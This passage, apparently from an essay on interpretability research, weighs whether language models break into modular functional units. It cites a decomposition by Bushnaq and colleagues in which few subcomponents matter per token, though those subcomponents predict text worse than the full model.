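Only one objection implies that there are no basic units to find, which is that a network might use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues write that such a network could not be divided into separate functional units. Their decomposition partly supports modularity, since only a small fraction of the subcomponents matter for a typical token. But those subcomponents alone predict text much worse than the full model does. The experiment cannot show whether the model is only roughly modular or the method has not yet found the right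 pieces.
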